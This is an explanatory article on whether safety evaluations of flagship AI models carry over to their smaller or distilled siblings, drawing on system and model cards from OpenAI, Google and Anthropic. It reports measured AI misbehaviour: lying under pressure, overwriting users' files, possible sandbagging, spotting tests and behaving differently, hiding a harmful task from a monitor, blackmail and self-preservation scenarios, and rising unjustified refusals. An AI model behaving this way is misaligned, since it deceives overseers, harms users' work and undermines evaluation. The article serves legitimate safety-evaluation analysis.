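# Do a flagship AI model's safety evaluations hold for its smaller distilled versions?

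## Model families, distillation and the kinds of safety evaluation

Developers usually release large language models in families. Each family has a flagship, the largest or most capable model at that release, and one or more siblings that are smaller, faster or cheaper to run. Some siblings learn partly by imitating a larger model, which is called distillation. Anthropic's Claude comes in Opus, Sonnet and Haiku sizes, and Google's Gemini in Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. Developers report a model's safety tests at release in a system card, which Google calls a model card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

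Suppose a developer has spent months testing whether its flagship model can help someone grow a pathogen, whether it deceives users, and whether its refusals hold up under attack. The developer now wants to release a cheaper model from the same family, which may well end up with more users than the flagship. Repeating every test would take time and money, but skipping them all would assume that the two models are alike in every way that matters for safety. Transfer means using one model's results as evidence about another model that never took the test, and the reference model is the one that was fully tested. Whether transfer is reasonable depends on how the developer made the cheaper model and on what the test measures.

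### How distillation works

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. The researchers' large models were accurate but too slow to serve to many users, so they trained small models to reproduce the large ones' outputs. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

The method works because a teacher's output contains more than its best guess. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier assigns nearly all its probability to the right answer, but it also assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These small probabilities carry information about how the classifier generalises, which is missing when a student is trained only on correct labels. Hinton and colleagues called the full set of probabilities "soft targets". They made the small ones count for more in training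 by raising the "temperature", a number that divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the distribution.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to each digit. Even when trained this way without any images of 3s, the smaller network recognised most 3s in the test, and it got 98.6% of them right after one adjustment to its bias for answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

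A language model does the same kind of classification over and over. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Distillation adjusts the student until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. The usual objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

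Each $x_i$ is one training input, meaning the text so far, and $N$ is the number of inputs. The expression $p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_i)$ is the teacher's list of probabilities for the next token given that text, with the dot standing for "every possible token". $p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_i)$ is the student's list. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the student's internal weights, which are the only thing that changes; the teacher stays fixed. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a vocabulary:

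$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the tokens. The result is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.09 (using natural logarithms). A student that gives them 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01 also ranks the first token highest, but its divergence is about 0.20, mostly because it gives so little probability to the third token. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) describes this as "mode-covering" behaviour, meaning that the student has to put some probability wherever the teacher does. The divergence is averaged only over inputs in the training set, so a low value does not guarantee how the student will behave on other inputs.

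Storing a probability for every token at every position takes a lot of space. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes approximating the teacher's distribution with a "k-sparse" version, which keeps probabilities for only $k$ tokens at each position. Another method takes even less space: the teacher writes text, and the student trains on it as ordinary data. Kim and Rush (2016) described this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. A trained teacher produces a high-scoring translation of each sentence in the training set, and the student trains on those translations.

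Training a student on text the teacher writes is closely related to training it on soft targets. If the teacher samples the text from its own probabilities, the student's average training loss equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher. The student cannot change that term, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence. Each sampled text is one draw from the teacher's distribution, whereas soft targets give the distribution itself, so the student needs more data to learn the same thing from text. Kim and Rush had the teacher search for a likely output instead of sampling one, which discards the less likely alternatives. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) adds that training on text can pass on the teacher's written reasoning along with its answers.

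Some recent methods use on-policy distillation, in which the student rather than the teacher generates the text, and the teacher scores it using its own token probabilities. These methods often use the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student for producing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

All of these methods produce an imperfect copy. Hinton and colleagues noted that a small model typically cannot match its teacher's soft targets exactly. Further training then changes the copy again. Google's account of Gemini 2.5 has a separate section on post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant, with supervised examples, reward models and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, likewise reports "substantial posttraining and finetuning", including reinforcement learning from human and AI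 feedback. So even where a developer confirms distillation, the model that reaches users has been trained further since, and that training may differ from its teacher's.

### What the tests measure

Safety evaluations test different things. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), written for a cheaper and faster relative of Grok 4, groups them into dual-use capabilities, concerning propensities and abuse potential.

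A capability evaluation measures the best a model can do at a task. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast on the text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology, and the model answered 54.5% correctly. xAI removed the model's safeguards first, which makes sense because a refusal would have looked like an inability to answer.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do. OpenAI's test of destructive actions is a good example. Testers give the model a job in a workspace into which they have planted a user's changes and data, and they measure how often the model does the job without overwriting them. Nobody asks the model to delete anything. (The line between "can't" and "doesn't" is blurry in this test: a model may overwrite a file through carelessness or because it never noticed the change.)

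Safeguard evaluations test protections against misuse, which can be trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests, or added around it, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 uses attackers who probe, adapt and escalate over a long conversation, and scores each response by how much it would help someone do harm. OpenAI runs it without the full set of production safeguards, so the score mostly reflects the trained protections.

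Whether a flagship's results apply to a sibling model depends on the kind of test. For capability tests, the developer needs to show that the sibling is no better than the flagship at the skill being tested. If so, the flagship's result is an upper bound on the sibling's. This is the core of the argument that testing a flagship is enough to cover its weaker siblings.

Propensities have no such upper limit, because being worse at chemistry does not make a model more honest or more careful with other people's files. Anthropic (2026) notes in its online summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, its current small model, that a less capable model may still behave in ways the company did not intend, and it tested Haiku 5.5 for that risk. Propensity scores also vary within a single model. In xAI's test of lying under pressure, Grok 4 Fast was dishonest in 47% of cases when it reasoned before answering and in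 63% when it did not. A short instruction to be truthful cut those figures to 21% and 54%. Because one added instruction can more than halve a model's rate of dishonesty, a score from a different model is weak evidence of that rate.

Whether a safeguard test applies to a smaller sibling depends on which layer the developer tested. Trained refusals are stored in a model's own weights, so the sibling must have learned them too. An external filter can protect any model, but only if the developer applies it to that model. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.6 safeguards as "adapted to each model's capability profile". The card's introduction lists Sol and Terra, but not Luna, as running with new classifiers that read their internal activity during generation. Testing Sol with all its safeguards therefore does not establish how well Luna's different set works.

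In its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind relied on results from the larger Gemini 3 Pro for dangerous capabilities, because it considered Flash less capable. But for content safety, it ran automated tests on Flash itself and had specialist red teams test it manually.

### Thresholds and rule-outs

Capability results matter most when they bear on a threshold, a level of dangerous skill at which the developer has said it will require stronger protections. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. It also sets an "alert threshold" below each level, meant to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment.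 In April 2026 Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that could appear at lower levels of skill.

OpenAI's levels are High and Critical. OpenAI treats Sol, Terra and Luna all as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found none of them High in AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for that model, the company responded with measures including stricter isolation during development and encryption of the model's saved copies.

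A rule-out is a finding that a model falls below a threshold. It is a claim about the most a model can do, so its reliability depends on how hard testers try to bring out the model's full abilities. Google therefore tries to give models suitable tools and extra computing time in its evaluations. If the evaluations find no tracked or critical level, the framework treats the model's risk as acceptable for release.

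If a flagship model is below a capability threshold, a sibling that is weaker in that skill is below it too. But the developer learns almost nothing about which side the sibling is on if the flagship is above the threshold. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5. It had released the larger Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its ASL-3 protections, the stricter of the two sets it was then using, and their results could not show that Haiku needed less. Anthropic ran automated rule-out tests in biology and autonomy on the final version of Haiku, found it well below the ASL-3 thresholds, and released it under the lighter ASL-2 standard.

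A developer may also need both kinds of reasoning for a single sibling model. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as having crossed its CB-1 threshold, which covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and deploys it with matching filters. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns the development of new weapons. In this area, Anthropic estimated that Haiku 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 and other larger models, none of which had reached CB-2, and concluded that Haiku had not reached it either.

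### What developers disclose about where small models come from

Google's Gemini 2.5 report is unusually clear that models in that series of "Flash size and below" use distillation, as in the 1.5 series, though the passage does not name the teacher model.

The newer Gemini cards are vaguer. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Flash "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". Flash may have been distilled from Pro, but the phrase is too broad to show how Google made it. The card uses the same words in its entries for architecture and training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also describes that model, an upgrade of the same class, as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) does the same for a much lighter model built for cheap, high-volume work such as translation.

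Anthropic says the training data for Haiku 4.5 includes "data we generated internally" and does not mention distillation. For Haiku 5.5 it mentions "synthetic data generated by other models", which sounds closer to training on a teacher's text. But it uses the same words for Sonnet 5.5 and for Opus 5.5, which it calls its leading model, and the summary does not name the other models for any of the three. OpenAI describes the training of Sol, Terra and Luna together and does not mention distillation. Neither does xAI's section on the training of Grok 4 Fast. Any of these models could still be a student of its flagship or of an unreleased model.

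Comparing models within a family can show whether their safety scores differ, but not whether distillation caused the difference. On OpenAI's test of destructive actions, Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites and Luna scored 0.73. Sol's score would therefore have been a poor substitute for testing Luna. But the gap isn't evidence that distillation makes models more prone to destructive actions, because Luna is smaller and may have had different data or safety training. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI distilled Luna or, if it did, from which model. Matching scores are just as ambiguous, because the same post-training can make two models behave alike even if neither learned from the other. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers need a known teacher and a known student, which in practice mostly means training the models themselves.

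The missing information also makes it harder to choose a reference model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) says the model is based on Gemini 3 Flash, but bases its conclusion about dangerous capabilities mainly on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then the most generally capable model in the series, with extra cybersecurity tests on 3.5 Flash itself. Four months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) card named Gemini 3.7 Flash as both the model's base and its reference for dangerous capabilities. The most capable related model is a sensible reference for ruling out a dangerous capability, even if it wasn't used to train the model being assessed. But checking for tendencies a student model might pick up from its teacher requires looking at the teacher, which people outside the company may be unable to identify.

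## The case for letting the flagship's results cover the smaller model

The argument for relying on a reference model is that the flagship is below a capability threshold and its sibling is no more capable in the relevant skills, so the sibling is below the threshold too. This reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute one of the two premises.

The argument does not depend on distillation, because the developer has to compare the finished models however it made them. So it can apply to Terra and Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 models, whether or not OpenAI distilled them.

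The flagship's results can cover a smaller model even if the smaller model is better at some tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework) describes each Critical Capability Level as a minimal set of capabilities, so a model that lacks any one of them is below the level. Suppose a cyberattack takes both skilled programming and good judgement about which software flaws to pursue, and the flagship fails because of its judgement. A smaller model that programs better will still fail if its judgement is no better. To rely on this argument, the developer has to know which skill held the flagship back and compare the two models on it.

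### How much room the flagship's score leaves

No comparison between two models is exact, so a careful developer allows for the chance that the sibling is somewhat better than the flagship. Transfer then holds as long as

$$s_F + \delta < T$$

Here $s_F$ is the flagship's score on a test, $\delta$ is the largest advantage the sibling could plausibly have on it, and $T$ is the threshold score.

OpenAI's ProtocolQA Open-Ended test has 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. Each question introduces a serious error into a protocol, describes the bad result in the lab, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and used their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as its indicative threshold. Sol scored 43.5%, which is 10.5 percentage points below the threshold. A sibling would need about 12 more correct answers than Sol to pass it.

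If OpenAI had tested only Sol and had good reason to think that no sibling could beat it by more than 5 points, the worst case would be 48.5% and transfer would hold. If it could only rule out an advantage of more than 15 points, the worst case would be 58.5% and transfer would fail. Sol's score is the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come from how much the developer knows about the sibling.

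$\delta$ has to allow for both chance and real differences in skill. With 108 questions, a score of 43.5% has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so two equally skilled models could easily score several points apart. Assuming no real difference in skill would be too optimistic, since Terra outscored Sol on another of OpenAI's biology tests.

(The example only illustrates the arithmetic. OpenAI ran ProtocolQA on all three models, and Sol did best. Three of its four tests for the High level in biology came out above their thresholds, which is why it treats the whole family as High.)

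Weak testing makes the same margin look larger than it is. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more ability. If Sol could have reached 50% on ProtocolQA with better tools, the real margin would be 4 points. The argument could also fail if the flagship recognised the test and underperformed on purpose, since a smaller model that didn't might then score higher. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

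### A flagship above the threshold

The argument does not work in reverse, because a smaller model can fall below a threshold that the flagship exceeds. Sol scored 55.5% on a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions, against an indicative threshold of 31%. A smaller model could score 10 points lower and still exceed the threshold, but not 30 points lower. OpenAI had to test the smaller models to find out whether they exceeded 31%, and all of them did.

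Before GPT-5.6, anyone who inferred a smaller OpenAI model's rating from its flagship's would have been wrong. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, but GPT-5.6 was the first family whose smaller members received a High rating in any category.

A developer can always be cautious and treat the smaller model as if it were above the threshold too. That takes no extra capability testing, but it has a downside for users. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's stricter cyber safeguards can interfere with harmless work, and it lets users retry blocked prompts on less capable models. Giving every small model Sol's safeguards would make that option much less useful.

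### Google's Flash and Flash-Lite models

Google has argued that a flagship's results cover most of its small Gemini 3 models, though its reasons have changed. When Google DeepMind let Gemini 3 Pro's results cover the "less capable" Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, Pro had not reached any Critical Capability Level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* card (March 2026) uses the same reasoning with a newer reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. Flash-Lite is very likely the weaker model. It scored 16.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%. The exam doesn't measure dangerous skills directly, but a model that far behind is unlikely to be ahead in expert biology.

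By May, Google DeepMind was making a narrower claim. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) card no longer described the small model as less capable than 3.1 Pro, which 3.5 Flash outscored on several coding and agent benchmarks. Instead, the company wrote that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance with respect to frontier safety. The argument for applying the flagship's results to the smaller model depends on this claim about frontier safety, not on the smaller model being less capable overall.

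Google ran extra cybersecurity tests on 3.5 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold in that domain. The new model stayed below the critical level. Testing a model directly when the reference model is close to a threshold is a sensible way to apply the margin version of the argument.

Two more models followed in July. Google DeepMind's cards for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) both rely on 3.1 Pro in the same way, but only the 3.6 Flash card mentions extra cyber tests. The difference may be reasonable, since Flash-Lite scored only 54.0% on a benchmark of coding work in a terminal, against 73.8% for 3.1 Pro. But Google doesn't give the scores behind its comparison in either card or explain how large an increase would count as "material", so an outsider can't work out the margin.

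In August, Google changed course and assessed a Flash model domain by domain instead of relying on a Pro model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) card. The model reached no tracked or critical level, but it did reach the alert thresholds for cybersecurity and for the first critical level in the CBRN domain. Some of the experts who red-teamed it got accurate, actionable information about every stage of both harmful scenarios they tried. Google still placed it below the critical level because its average scores were modest and it gave some details only when an expert steered the conversation.

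3.7 Flash was also stronger than 3.1 Pro at situational awareness, which includes recognizing that it is being tested. The two performed similarly on stealth tests. The direct tests were worth doing because, if Google had relied on 3.1 Pro again, the claim of no material increase would have been doubtful for at least one skill its framework tracks.

In September, Google DeepMind again relied on a reference model, using 3.7 Flash's results to cover 3.8 Flash. It had found no meaningful new capabilities or material increases between the two, and concluded that 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level. The models are closely related and were released less than a month apart, which makes a large jump in capability less likely. But 3.7 Flash had reached alert thresholds in two domains. Google had run extra tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, and gave an earlier cybersecurity alert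 as the reason. The 3.8 Flash card refers to "assessments" in general and reports no extra tests in either domain. This is the weakest use of the argument in the series, because the margin is thin and the evidence about the new model is the least specific.

Google's newest small model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, needs a new reference model. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it in November as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks and agents. LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) treats it as the replacement for 3.8 Flash, and *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Fernandez, 2026) describes it as an adaptation of Gemini 4 Carbon. Google reserves Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon for longer reasoning. Either of these larger models could serve as the reference for any capability level that the larger model has not reached, provided Hydrogen is no better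 at the relevant skills. Hydrogen would need its own tests for any level that Carbon or Argon has reached.

### Content safety and chains of comparison

Google does not extend the coverage argument to content safety, which it tests anew on every Flash and Flash-Lite model. On the automated test of safety across languages, 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash, even though Google had found no material increase in dangerous capabilities between the two. Google would have missed this change if it had carried over the score from 3.7 Flash. It calls the change slight and reports that the losses its staff reviewed by hand were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

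The automated tests also show what can happen when a developer compares each model only with the one before it. The table gives the change in percentage points at each step. In every column, a plus sign means the model got worse.

| Model | Compared with | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
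| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

Unjustified refusals, where a model turns down a request it could have answered safely, rose at every step. The increases total about 3 points, though none was much more than a point and Google described the rate as low each time. Multilingual results improved for three releases, and then 3.8 Flash lost almost exactly what 3.6 Flash had gained. These comparisons are rough because Google revises its tests and warns against comparing results across model cards.

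The same thing could happen with dangerous capabilities. Suppose a fully tested model has a margin of 10.5 points, as Sol does on ProtocolQA, and the developer treats any increase below 4 points as immaterial. One successor could gain up to 4 points and still be safely covered. If each new model relies on the one before, the third successor could be almost 12 points above the tested model and over the threshold, although every individual comparison looked fine. For a chain of $n$ successors, the condition becomes

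$$s_F + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n < T$$

where each $\delta$ is the largest plausible gain at one step.

So far Google has mostly avoided this problem. It compared 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite directly with 3.1 Pro, so differences could not build up from one model to the next. It then fully tested 3.7 Flash, and since then it has relied on comparison only for 3.8 Flash. If Google covered another model by comparing it only with 3.8 Flash, that model would be two steps from 3.7 Flash, which was already at two alert thresholds. Comparing every new model with the last fully tested one would keep the distance to one step.

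### OpenAI's rule-out for the GPT-5.6 family

OpenAI applies the argument most clearly to its Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

To rule this out, OpenAI gave Sol large amounts of computing time to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol kept up its research for days at a time. It found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control over how the software behaved, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to Sol's poor judgement, both in choosing which leads to pursue in depth and in turning crashes into something an attacker could use.

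OpenAI did not report repeating this work on Terra and Luna. It reasoned that what it had ruled out for Sol was also ruled out for them, because both are smaller and did worse on proxy tests, which measure related skills and take fewer resources to run. One proxy was a set of 63 hacking challenges, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model had rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7%, Terra came between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Another benchmark tested whether models could turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks. Sol again scored highest, Terra was about level with GPT-5.5, and Luna was about level with GPT-5.4.

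These rankings support the conclusion because they put both siblings below Sol and close to two older models that OpenAI had also kept below Critical. However, the proxies start from prepared challenges or known flaws, whereas Sol's main weakness was choosing which leads to follow in real software. A sibling could be worse than Sol at the challenges but better at choosing leads. That seems unlikely, but even a short direct comparison on that skill would strengthen OpenAI's case.

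The Critical level in biology is harder to judge. OpenAI concluded that none of the three models needs to be treated as Critical, but its tables for the three relevant tests give scores only for Sol and older models. OpenAI explained why Sol's cybersecurity result covers the other two models, but it didn't do the same for biology, where the margins differ a lot from test to test.

In one test, the model designs DNA sequences that should bind strongly to certain proteins, and OpenAI compares them with designs from a free software tool. Sol's designs won 13.7% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. The three older models in the table scored between 12.8% and 16.5%, so there is no sign that a sibling could close the 76-point gap. In another test, the model has to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target. Sol succeeded 7.6% of the time, against a threshold of 30%, and no older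 model did better than 3.5%, so letting the flagship's results cover the smaller model looks safe here too.

The margin is much smaller in the third test, in which the model predicts how well variants of a viral shell will package. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model put every variant in the right order. Sol scored 0.529, and the threshold is 0.600. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, so a new flagship generation made almost no difference. The model gets 5,000 labelled examples, a graphics processor and a programming environment, so a smaller model that is good at routine data science might do about as well as Sol. It would have to do noticeably better than Sol to cross the threshold, so OpenAI's conclusion is probably right. But scores for Terra and Luna would have been more useful here than on the other two tests.

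### What the developer saves

Some tests are easy to repeat. Once the 19 scientists had set the baseline for ProtocolQA, OpenAI could give the same questions to any number of models, and it gave them to all three GPT-5.6 models. Repeating a test is harder when it needs people, special equipment or days of computing. Outside groups tested only Sol for dangerous capabilities. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested it in biology, and the security company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute tested it in cybersecurity. Irregular's hardest benchmark uses current software and hardware, and a shortage of devices affected how many challenges it could run on each model. Testing Terra and Luna as well would have required more people, equipment and computing time.

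Google's assessment of 3.7 Flash also needed people: biology and chemistry experts for red-teaming, and participants for studies of whether the model could manipulate them. The release schedule leaves little time for such work. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, has 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. A rule that every model must go through the full set of human studies would probably mean slower releases or shallower studies. (Google has economised on reporting in a similar way. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it promised a detailed technical report once per model family.)

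Concentrating the expensive work on one model can also make people safer. A new dangerous capability will usually appear first in the most capable model, so an extra week of expert testing there should give an earlier warning than a week spent on a weaker model. If the stronger model passes, the result covers the others, although EU rules set conditions for relying on it in this way. The developer must keep checking which model is strongest in each domain. By August 2026, the larger Gemini model was no longer always the strongest, as the situational-awareness results for 3.7 Flash showed.

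Cost can also limit tests of behaviour, and the coverage argument doesn't apply to those tests. OpenAI predicts how often a new model will break content rules by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counting the violations. For GPT-5.6, it did this only with Sol because it was still expanding use of the method. It predicted about as many violations overall for Sol as for GPT-5.5, but that forecast can't be applied to Terra or Luna.

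## The case for testing every member of a family

A developer can reliably apply a flagship's safety results to a smaller model only if it already knows how the two compare. Those who favor testing every member of a family doubt that anyone can know this without running the tests.

Each member has its own weights and its own later training, and training that makes a model faster or more obedient can also cause unintended changes. For example, OpenAI separately trains and tunes the classifiers that read Sol's and Terra's internal activity, because the patterns of activity differ between the two models. If a classifier built for Sol needs retraining before it works on Terra, other findings about Sol may also need to be retested on Terra.

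Small models also tend to reach the most people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes new versions of Sol and Luna. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers got the new Sol, while Free and Go users got a new default model, which by elimination must be Luna. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) presents Haiku as a model for "high-volume, cost-sensitive tasks" and recommends it as a subagent to which Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 can hand parts of a coding job, so someone who pays for the flagship may have Haiku doing some of the work. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, gives its price as 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what Haiku 4.5 cost. At high volumes even rare faults add up, since one that appears once in 100,000 conversations would appear 1,000 times in a hundred million.

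Anthropic comes close to doing this in practice, and its tests have found things that nobody could have inferred from a flagship's results. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model from June 2026, "does not advance our capability frontier", so a developer that tested only its strongest models would have skipped it. Anthropic tested it and judged its alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions) very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 improved in long conversations about influence operations and surveillance but got worse on weapons scenarios when Anthropic ran it without a system prompt.

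The main objection to testing every model in a family is cost, and developers have mostly responded by testing smaller models separately, but with fewer tests.

### Lighter testing of Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic's October 2025 assessment of Claude Haiku 4.5 is a well-documented example. Anthropic kept the model under the lighter ASL-2 standard based on automated biology and autonomy tests, in which it compared the model mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, another ASL-2 model. To get closer to the model's full ability, Anthropic tested several snapshots, including "helpful-only" ones without the usual training to refuse, and reported results for the one that scored highest on most tests.

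The autonomy threshold was 50% on a set of hard software problems. Haiku solved 36.6% on average, almost exactly the same as Sonnet 4. Haiku scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of five biology tests, but on one long virology task it scored 0.76 against Sonnet 4's 0.60, mainly because it did better on the parts about designing genetic sequences. On a second virology task it did badly at sequence design and scored 0.17 against 0.58, so Anthropic concluded that the skill was not robust. If Anthropic had guessed from the model's size, it would have made the same decision about safeguards, but it would not have known about the high score.

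Anthropic also ran an automated audit of Haiku's behaviour, in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as the user. Sonnet 4.5 could write Haiku's system prompt, invent tools and their outputs, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. It then scored 830 transcripts for deception, flattery, self-preservation and 15 other traits. Smaller checks tested whether Haiku was biased in its own favour, cheated on coding tasks, or could finish a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. Haiku also took the same kinds of refusal tests as Sonnet 4.5, along with tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a file or web page the model reads.

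Anthropic left out several things it had done for larger models:

| What Anthropic skipped | Its reason |
|---|---|
| Examination of the model's internals | To keep its interpretability researchers on models at the frontier |
| Trials of how much the model helps people, and expert red-teaming | These need human participants and a lot of resources, while automated tests give fast, repeatable results |
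| Testing by government partners before release | Haiku 4.5 was not a frontier model |
| A full assessment of the model's possible welfare | The model did not advance capabilities, so Anthropic expected no substantial new concerns |

Most of these reasons depend on Haiku being less capable than frontier models. That is a good reason to skip expensive capability tests, but a weaker reason to skip examining its internals, which is done partly to check whether a model's good behaviour is genuine.

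In about 9% of the audit transcripts, Haiku showed clear signs of suspecting a test, more than three times the rate for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic also ran three staged scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for a crime. Haiku recognised them as tests so often that Anthropic did not trust its near-perfect results and chose not to report them in full. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. More conversations with it may not reveal whether that happened, but examining its internal activity could provide a different kind of evidence.

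Anthropic relied partly on Sonnet 4.5 instead. It thought evaluation awareness was very unlikely to be "hiding urgent behavioral issues" in Haiku, citing the encouraging internal audit of Sonnet 4.5, that model's good behaviour in use, and Haiku's more limited abilities. This applies a finding about one model's behaviour to another, and behavioural findings have the least support for transfer. Anthropic had some grounds for doing so, because its behaviour audit of both models found no large differences. But two models that had both learned to spot tests would also look alike in such an audit. Sonnet's internals could settle the question for Haiku only if the two models had similar internals, which Anthropic had not checked.

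The system card's account of Claude Haiku 4.5's safety is more cautious than the launch announcement's, and safer to rely on. The announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, calls it "our safest model yet" on the audit's overall measure, ahead of Sonnet 4.5 by a statistically significant amount. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it was not confident in such fine comparisons because of evaluation awareness.

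### What 830 conversations can reveal

Suppose a developer runs 830 independent trials and never sees a certain bad behaviour. If the behaviour's true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{830}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{830} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/830} \approx 0.0036$$

A clean result is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.36%, or one conversation in 280. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. At that rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day could produce about 3,600 incidents daily. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials.

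A sample of 830 is much better at catching common faults than rare ones. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations would almost certainly turn up at least once, but many of the faults developers worry about are far rarer. For example, OpenAI forecast from past ChatGPT conversations that Sol would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. A random sample of 830 replies would have only about a 7% chance of containing one that did.

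This calculation doesn't apply to Haiku's audit. Anthropic reported average scores instead of counting events, and the trials weren't independent. The situations tested were also very different from ordinary use, because the auditor set out to provoke bad behaviour. The audit could therefore overstate how often a fault occurs in practice, or miss one that only appears in routine tasks the auditor never tried.

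Many of the scenarios also gave the model no realistic chance to show a particular fault. Anthropic says this too, and warns that the absolute scores are not generally informative. For example, if only 40 of the 830 conversations gave the model an opening to help someone steal its weights, and it never did, the true rate in that situation could still be as high as about 7%.

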